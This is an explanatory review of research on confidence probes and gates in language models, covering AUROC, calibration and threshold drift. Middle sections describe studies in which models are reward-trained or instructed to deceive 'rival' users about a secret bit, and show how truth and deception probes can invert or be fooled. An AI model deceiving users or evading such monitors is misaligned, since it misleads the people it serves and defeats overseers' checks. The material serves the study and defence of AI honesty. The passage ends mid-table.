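# Internal Confidence Signals in Language Models: Testing Whether They Track Truth, Cause Behaviour and Withstand Pressure

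## Confidence signals, probes and the gates that use them

A confidence signal is a number from a language model that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Language models write right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose, so a reader usually can't tell them apart by tone. A system can instead use a gate, which is a rule that shows the answer when the signal is high, and withholds it or sends the question to a person or a larger model when the signal is low.

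The alternative to a gate is to train the model itself to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares that approach with a separate selector, which leaves the answering model unchanged and only decides whether to show its answer. Some intervention is necessary because ordinary scoring encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses.

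### A score from inside the model

Some confidence signals come from the model's output. Others come from its internal activations, and those need a little machinery.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. In a transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. The picture most researchers have of this process comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

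new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that later layers can recover what an early layer wrote because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it. An activation is the content of the stream at one token and one layer.

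A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label. To build one for correctness, researchers ask the model a few thousand questions, save an activation for each, grade the answers, and fit the probe to predict the grades from the activations. This doesn't change the model's own weights. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so fitting the probe means choosing those weights.

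One way to choose them is logistic regression. With $h$ for the activation, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means searching for the $w$ and $b$ that give the highest probability to the grades the answers actually received. The output looks like a probability, though it may not behave like one.

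The difference between class means is cruder and needs no search. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the activations for questions the model got right, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and subtracted: $w = \mu_{true} - \mu_{false}$. A new activation gets the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, right answers averaged (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1). Then $w$ is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second number makes no difference, since right and wrong answers don't differ on it. This score is a distance along a line and makes no pretence of being a probability. It is also cheap to learn: 160 graded questions gave solid performance in these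 experiments, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

### The families of signal

Researchers mostly compare signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the signal tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

The signal that takes the least computation is token confidence, which is based on the probability a model gives each possible next token. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the average logarithm of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token. But a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *The Internal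 State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that the open model OPT-6.7b gave the whole sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Averaging over tokens removes much of the penalty for length, but rare words still lower the score. OPT-6.7b gave the true but oddly worded statement that Kevin Durant is a "basketeer" a probability thousands of times lower than the false statement that he is a baseball player.

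A related approach is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. This misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a logistic-regression probe on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. Semantic entropy did better on Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.884 against 0.813) and the probe did better on Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), so neither is better in general. Combining them usually beat semantic entropy alone.

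Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and much of the later work builds on that paper. The prompt shows the model a question and its own proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The model's choice is its self-judgement, and the probability it assigns to "True", P(True), is the confidence signal. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was not very informative. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them.

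Verbal confidence is what the model states in words or numbers when asked how sure it is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six open models to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. On TriviaQA, the stated figures had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for the difference-of-means probe. But on simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

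For trained probes, a lot depends on which token the probe reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the last token of the question. At that point, attention has been able to draw on the whole question but the model hasn't started its answer, so the score can only be a forecast of whether the answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues earlier used a version of this idea called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Strictly, this was more than a probe, because they trained the whole model along with the extra output.

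Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a model's activations at the last word of a statement can be used to tell if the statement is true. They wrote about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples, gave 54%, barely above chance.

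Models can state an answer partway through their reasoning, which makes it hard to define "before the answer". In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) first cut a small model's solutions to logic puzzles just before the line reading "FINAL ANSWER". An audit found that 56% of the usable solutions had already stated the correct conclusion above that line, so a probe reading there could be checking an answer rather than predicting one. Kirin then read only the first 48 tokens and kept only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe still reached 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Some of the probe's score may come from recognising hard questions.

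A probe can also score every token and combine the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) needed this approach to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over a long prompt can hide one harmful passage, so several of their designs take a maximum instead.

### From a score to a decision

A gate releases an answer only if the answer's confidence score reaches a set threshold. The gate's coverage is the share of answers it releases. Raising the threshold normally makes the released answers more accurate but reduces coverage, and a gate can avoid releasing any wrong answers by releasing none at all.

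Phillips and colleagues set the threshold in the usual way. They take a batch of graded answers, choose a tolerable error rate, and pick the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among released answers within that limit. If the batch happens to contain unusually few errors, the threshold can be too permissive, so *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the limit to a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. Gates can also have two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues describe a system that relies on its probe at very high and very low scores and sends everything in between to a language model. It sent about 8% of inputs to the language model and made fewer errors than the language model did alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini to detect misuse, not to assess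 truth.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A signal is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. Kadavath and colleagues call AUROC "indifferent to calibration" because it depends only on ranking. Halving every score of a calibrated signal leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. Conversely, if a model is right 70% of the time, a signal that scores every answer at 0.7 has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5.

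A high AUROC does not determine how a gate performs at the one threshold it uses. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a gate releases 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, it releases 630 + 60 = 690 answers, of which 91.3% are right. The same threshold can give different results when conditions change.

| What changes | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Share right among released |
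|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 69.0% | 91.3% |
| All scores drift upwards | 693 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 93.3% | 74.3% |
| Questions get harder, release rates stay the same | 360 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 48.0% | 75.0% |
| The gate releases 60% of right and 70% of wrong answers | 420 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The upward drift and the harder questions remove most of the gate's benefit without changing the AUROC. In the last row, the gate is worse than no gate, since releasing every answer would have given 70%. This happens whenever a gate releases a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

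That last case would usually show up in the AUROC, but it doesn't have to. AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs that the signal puts in the correct order. In the original gate, 90% of right answers sit above the threshold and 80% of wrong ones below it, so at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs are in order. In the broken gate, 40% of right answers sit below the threshold and 70% of wrong ones above it, so at least 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of pairs are out of order and at most 72% are in order. Both gates could therefore have an AUROC of 0.72, though only with a contrived set of scores.

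The milder failures are common in practice. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detection in cars, lists three reasons a threshold fails in new conditions: the scores separate right from wrong cases less well, there are more wrong cases, or the scores have shifted. Engineers can fix only the last of these by choosing a new threshold.

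Azaria and Mitchell seem to have found a shift. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, their last-layer classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but only 62% accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, where it classified too many sentences as true. They used a held-out 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold of about 0.87, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained a probe on mathematics problems in English and applied it to the same kind of problems in nine other languages. It ranked problems by likelihood of success nearly as well as probes trained in each language, with an average AUROC of 0.729 against 0.758. But the average gap between its predicted success rates and the actual ones was 0.125, four times the 0.031 of the native probes. The model's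 own accuracy also fell, from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that detect compliance. AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 between domains, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain typically gave 7% in others and 26–31% in the worst cases.

Thresholds sometimes still work on new data. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found little loss when moving them between datasets, provided the scoring method stayed the same. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo and He (2026) used a difference of means to build a gate that abstains when a supplied text doesn't contain the answer. Moving the gate's direction to a new dataset lowered accuracy by under 3 points on average. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*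 (2026), a threshold from one set of open-ended questions released no answers on another. This more alarming result probably deserves less weight, because thresholds set on graded examples from the new questions released none either, so the move can't be the whole explanation.

A signal with a good AUROC can still miss a strict error target, even when conditions don't change, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a cautious gate uses one at the extreme. Phillips and colleagues found that for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, gates that used only entropy signals repeatedly missed strict error targets by a wide margin. Some wrong answers were among the most confident, so any threshold that excluded them also excluded nearly all the other answers.

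Whether a gate can be trusted therefore depends on several facts about its signal that no single score supplies. One is what the signal measures. If the true answer and the expected answer coincide in every training example, a probe could have learned either, a problem known as aliasing. Another is whether the signal stays reliable when the wording, the subject or the pressure on the model changes. A third is whether the model itself uses the signal. Kirin's probe read information that the model may never have used, and testing this requires altering activations and observing the effect on behaviour. None of these properties guarantees the others. A model may not use a signal that a probe reads easily, it may use an inaccurate one, and an accurate one may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Trust also depends on whether the signal stays reliable after someone trains a model to score well on it.

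## Truth or the expected answer: what training labels leave undecided

Suppose researchers label a few thousand statements as true or false and fit a probe to the labels, intending it to measure truth. If most people believe every statement labelled true and reject every statement labelled false, then labelling the statements by "commonly believed" instead would give identical labels, and the fitted probe would have the same weights. Because of this aliasing, the training data can't show which of the two properties the probe has learned.

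Testing on held-out statements from the same source doesn't help, because the labels for truth and common belief agree there too. A signal that predicts truth with 99% accuracy on those statements also predicts common belief with 99% accuracy. Only statements where the two labels differ can show which one the signal tracks. The signal might also track the answer the prompt asks for, the answer the model is about to give, or the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right.

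### An old worry about truth probes

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a plan is carried out. Some plans produce good footage because all is well, and others because they tamper with the cameras. People who judge by the footage give both the same label, so training on their labels can't favour a readout of what happened over one of how the footage looks.

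*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raises a similar worry about probes like Azaria and Mitchell's. It gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and may then call a cow on a beach a camel. Adding photographs of cows on beaches is the remedy. The problem is harder to fix for truth, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence. That rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about how a higher minimum wage affects unemployment. The remaining statements tend to be easy to check and widely accepted. On these, a probe for "true and easily verified online" or for "true or asserted in textbooks" would do about as well as a probe for truth.

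Labelling errors make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the sentence that humans have five senses, which is more a common belief than a clear fact. If the label matches common belief, a probe that detects common belief scores higher on that example than a probe that detects truth.

This argument shows that the labels also fit properties other than truth, but not that any particular probe tracks one of them. The difference would hardly matter for some purposes. A gate that handles only easy trivia could work well with a probe for "true and commonly believed", and would go wrong mainly on popular misconceptions. But Levinstein and Herrmann also had evidence of a real problem, since five of the six probes they had trained without negated sentences scored below chance when tested on negated sentences.

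### Looking for truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on logic instead. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that ends in "yes" ($x^+$) and one that ends in "no" ($x^-$). Exactly one of the two is true, so a truth probe $p$ should give them probabilities that add up to 1, and it shouldn't give both of them one half. CCS looks for the probe with the lowest total, over all questions, of

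$$[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. The search uses no answers, but someone still has to decide afterwards which end of the probe's scale means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this standard perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. So if $h$ is "the question contains an even number of words", a probe that answers "yes" to exactly those questions is consistent and confident but useless for detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann had made the same point about probabilities. The chance that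 a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the chance that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a linear probe can express it, which is why the experiments matter. Farquhar and colleagues tried to recover the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did this well. When the researchers appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Those CCS probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

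No real dataset looks like that, so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt. Alice, described as an expert, was randomly assigned the view that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't include her view of the final example. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her answer, while the two simpler methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

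Farquhar and colleagues point out that, at least in the first version of the experiment, the probe may only detect whether the two words, each "positive" or "negative", are the same or different. This is another case of aliasing, since the same results could also come from a representation of what Alice believes.

An ordinary logistic-regression probe, fitted with correct labels, worked well throughout these experiments, as expected, because "Banana" couldn't help predict the sentiment labels. Labels therefore keep a probe from relying on features unrelated to truth, but they can't rule out a different feature that matches truth throughout the training data.

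### Training where the model is honest

That kind of rival is hard to avoid when researchers want to catch a model giving false answers, because they usually have labelled examples of the model behaving well, and in those examples the true answer is also the one the model gives.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built cases where the truth and the expected answer conflict. They trained 96 models across 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ.

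Probes on middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer when the model was about to give Bob's, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts. With this rule, their best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when they trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

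Labels helped here as well. CCS closed 54% of that second gap when it was trained on only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it was trained on all the data, including Bob's. These results call for some caution, partly because most of the models had received only a light form of fine-tuning. When the researchers updated all the weights, the best method's figure fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

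### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same ambiguity in a game simple enough to pin down exactly. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, as the setting of an "access flag". The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, in a code that changes on every trial. If the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the four labels are these:

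| Label | What it records | To an ally | To a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit that the rules require the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Output token | The letter that stands for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Emitted answer | The bit that the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The changing code separates the second label from the third. If the model answered in digits, a probe for the prescribed answer might only be detecting the character the model was about to print.

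Truth and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, so a probe fitted to ally trials alone is a probe for both. On rival trials they are opposites, which fixes the relation between the probe's two AUROCs. Pick one rival trial at random with bit 1 and another with bit 0, and call their probe scores $s_1$ and $s_0$. For truth, the trial with bit 1 should score higher, so with ties counted as half,

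$$A_{truth} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the trials that should score higher are those on which the model should report 1. Those are the trials with bit 0, so the two scores trade places:

$$A_{prescribed} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1)$$

Either $s_1$ is higher, or $s_0$ is higher, or they tie. These three probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

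$$A_{truth} + A_{prescribed} = 1$$

Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.6 and 0.2, and two with bit 0 score 0.9 and 0.4. Only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.4) is in the right order for truth, so the truth AUROC is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs sum to 1, as they would even if the scores were random. Jayabahu confirmed this sum at 751 combinations of model and layer, but that only checks the code, because the labels alone guarantee the sum.

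The identity matters when a truth probe's AUROC falls far below chance, as researchers have reported after ordinary reward training. In this game, a truth AUROC of 0.1 is also a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9, so the probe might have been tracking the prescribed answer all along. The low score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

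### What the probes found

Jayabahu rewarded Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely. Probes were then trained on activations from the last prompt token, just before the model chose its answer letter. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

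Other models, some trained with rewards and some merely instructed to deceive rivals, show how far this pattern extends:

| Model | Rivals answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
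| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 shows that information about the bit is present, since reversing the scores would give 0.994. But flipping a probe that tracks the prescribed answer would make it right about rivals and wrong about allies. The mixed-fitted probe has to fit both. In four reward-trained models, its cosine with the original probe at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, so it isn't a flipped copy, which would have a cosine of −1.

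In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe still worked at layer 16 of 42, but in one of the runs its score had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes start to follow the output in later layers. Reading an earlier layer would have avoided the inversion, but the two labels coincide on ally trials at every layer, so they can't be used to find where the switch happens.

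The last two models in the table didn't invert. Jayabahu split their deception rates by the true bit and found that each model told allies the truth and gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. That answer is wrong about half the time, so the overall rates look like those of a half-trained liar. The prescribed answer to rivals was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it would have scored near 0, and one that followed the constant emitted answer would have scored about 0.5. The probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so they mostly followed the truth. Perhaps these models never worked out the opposite of the bit, which left no strong competing feature for the probe to find, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. It does establish that aliased labels leave either outcome possible, because the two Llama models in the table had different outcomes even though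 they shared a base model and task and their training differed only in step size and batch size.

How often a model lies doesn't predict whether its probe inverts either. The probe inverted for the instructed Gemma, which deceived 80% of rivals. An instructed Mistral that answered in digits deceived every rival, yet its ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.970, though this model also played poorly, telling allies the truth only 53% of the time. Among models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, no ally-fitted probe had an AUROC above 0.056 at the final layer. Even for those models, the inverted probes can't distinguish the prescribed answer from the emitted one, because the two are identical when a model makes no mistakes.

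### When the labels agree most of the time

Aliasing can also be partial. Many deception probes train on pairs of prompts, one with an honest instruction and one with a deceptive instruction. The label is which instruction the prompt contained, and the hope is that the probe will detect lying. Jayabahu works out how often these two labels agree. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the agreement rate is

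$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}[(1 - d_h) + d_d]$$

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on about 78.5% of them. Gemma obeyed both instructions perfectly, which gives $\gamma = 1$ and complete aliasing. Calculating the agreement rate doesn't require a probe, and the rate determines how much data a proper test needs. If the labels agree 95% of the time, collecting 25 disagreements takes about 500 trials, and if they always agree, no number of trials is enough.

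Gemma did sometimes disobey when the instructions were more varied, and Jayabahu used those cases to test whether instruction-trained probes could distinguish lies from refusals to lie. Their performance depended on the wording. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 with one wording held out and 0.080 with another. A monitor built this way could therefore rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

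### Refitting a probe can look like a change in the model

Researchers can make a related mistake when they compare a model across prompts or training stages. They can refit the probe in each condition, or fit it once and apply it unchanged to the others. If they refit it, a change in the score may come from the model's activations or from the new probe, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

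Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B model. A frozen probe from one version, the reference, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted to each of those 14 versions' ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. The frozen probe's high scores suggest that no wording inverted the model's representation of truth, even where a refitted probe scored far below chance.

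The gap was widest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes were 100% accurate on that wording's held-out ally trials, so no check on ally data could have revealed that they would disagree. The model's behaviour wouldn't have revealed it either, because a second wording led to almost the same rate of deception (80.3%, against 80.5% for the first), but its refitted probe scored 0.998. Across 12 pairs of wordings with similar deception rates, the median difference in refitted scores was 0.335, compared with 0.025 in frozen scores for the 10 pairs that had them.

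Freezing a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the reward-trained Gemma, without refitting it, to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit. At one layer the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, but the truth had not disappeared, because refitted probes reached 1.000 on the same task by layer 24.

Refitting a probe can show whether information is still linearly readable, if the labels separate truth from the alternatives. Testing a frozen probe shows whether an existing readout still works. For a gate, the frozen probe's score usually matters more, because the system keeps the same probe while the prompts change. In the previous section, the English-trained mathematics probe was frozen, and the probes trained in each of the other languages were refitted.

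### What a readable bit leaves open

The improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 has two possible causes. Mixed fitting separated truth from the prescribed answer, but it also gave the probe about 700 training examples instead of roughly 350, including labelled rival trials. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels is unknown. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

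A larger limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may be reading a copy of that statement at the last token rather than something the model has worked out. The version with an inferred bit partly addresses this. Its prompt gives two quantities and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q, and the rule is sometimes reversed. In an instructed Gemma, mixed-fitted probes stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Separate probes could already read which quantity was larger and the direction of the rule at layers where the bit was unreadable. So the later-layer probe probably isn't reading a copied token or adding up those two facts.

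Fixing the rule in one direction created another confound, between the bit and "the first quantity is larger". A probe fitted under the fixed rule scored 1.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule stayed the same, and 0.000 at both layers when Jayabahu reversed it.

The inferred-bit result doesn't reproduce the main one, though. Reward training failed in all three attempts to teach a model to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit. The instructed Gemma lied on just over half of rival trials and answered allies correctly just 73% of the time. Its ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374. The stark contrast therefore comes from one game with one-letter answers and a bit that the prompt reveals. No one has shown that it holds for long answers or for facts that a model recalls from training.

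A probe may also read a bit that the model neither uses nor believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong. Someone who reverses every tip can make excellent forecasts, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions, and he doesn't trade on them. Following Jacqueline Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it in its task, and it can be wrong. Jayabahu's probes meet the first condition. An attempt to test the second by removing the bit from the activations was inconclusive, because new probes could still recover it.

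Showing that a model believes something would require separate evidence. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie for research don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes the successes and failures of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning. After testing four detectors, including two activation probes, they concluded that current methods can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

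## Correctness, the model's own opinion and cheap clues in the text

The models in the last section gave false answers because someone had trained or instructed them to. Most gates have to deal with ordinary mistakes instead, usually by using a correctness probe. Such a probe may have learned to detect whether the answer is right, whether the model would call it right if asked, or a surface feature that correlates with correctness, such as an easy topic. These three usually occur together, so this is another case of aliasing, though only a partial one.

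The difference matters most for confident errors. A gate whose signal tracks self-judgement, the model's assessment of its own answer, will tend to release wrong answers that the model judges correct. It would also be an indirect way of asking the model whether it is right.

### Right answers that the model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built a test from the cases where correctness and self-judgement disagree. Four open models answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a given role in a film, eight times each. Where a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen that request. Every answer then falls into one of four cells:

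| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

With $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ for the average activation in each cell, Lu defined a mixed direction, a self-judgement direction and a correctness direction:

$$W_{mix} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{self} = \tfrac{1}{2}[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)]$$

$$W_{correct} = \tfrac{1}{2}[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)]$$

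The mixed direction is the sum of $W_{self}$, which compares yes with no and gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and $W_{correct}$, which compares right with wrong and gives yes and no equal weight. A difference-of-means probe would find this direction if the model endorsed all its right answers and rejected all its wrong ones.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The second is 2 when the model says yes and −2 when it says no. The cell averages are then A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2), so $W_{self}$ is (0, 4), $W_{correct}$ is (2, 0) and $W_{mix}$ is (2, 4). Multiplying each activation by the mixed direction and adding up gives these scores:

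| Cell | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 | 10 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | 2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 | 6 |
| B: right, rejected | 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) | −6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | 2 × (−1) + 4 × (−2) | −10 |

The wrong answer that the model endorses (C) scores higher than the right answer that it rejects (B), because self-judgement shifts the activations more than correctness does. If correctness shifts them by $a$ in either direction and self-judgement by $b$, C outscores B by $4b^2 - 4a^2$, which here is 16 − 4 = 12.

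An ordinary test would hardly show the problem. If the model endorses 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the only right–wrong pairs ranked in the wrong order are those that compare a right answer it doesn't endorse (B) with a wrong answer it does (C). These make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all pairs, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.96 overall but 0 on the conflict cases, B and C. Only these cases can show whether the direction measures correctness or self-judgement, since a correctness signal should rank B higher and a self-judgement signal should rank C higher. On them, a direction's AUROCs for correctness and self-judgement add up to 1, as the AUROCs for truth and the prescribed answer did on Jayabahu's rival trials.

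Lu fitted the directions on one subject, then tested them unchanged on conflict cases from the other. The figures below are averages over middle and later layers. The last column gives results for a simple contrast, the average right answer minus the average wrong one, which Lu fitted to the grades without self-judgement labels.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction: AUROC for self-judgement | Correctness direction: AUROC for correctness | Plain contrast: AUROC for self-judgement |
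|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
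| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

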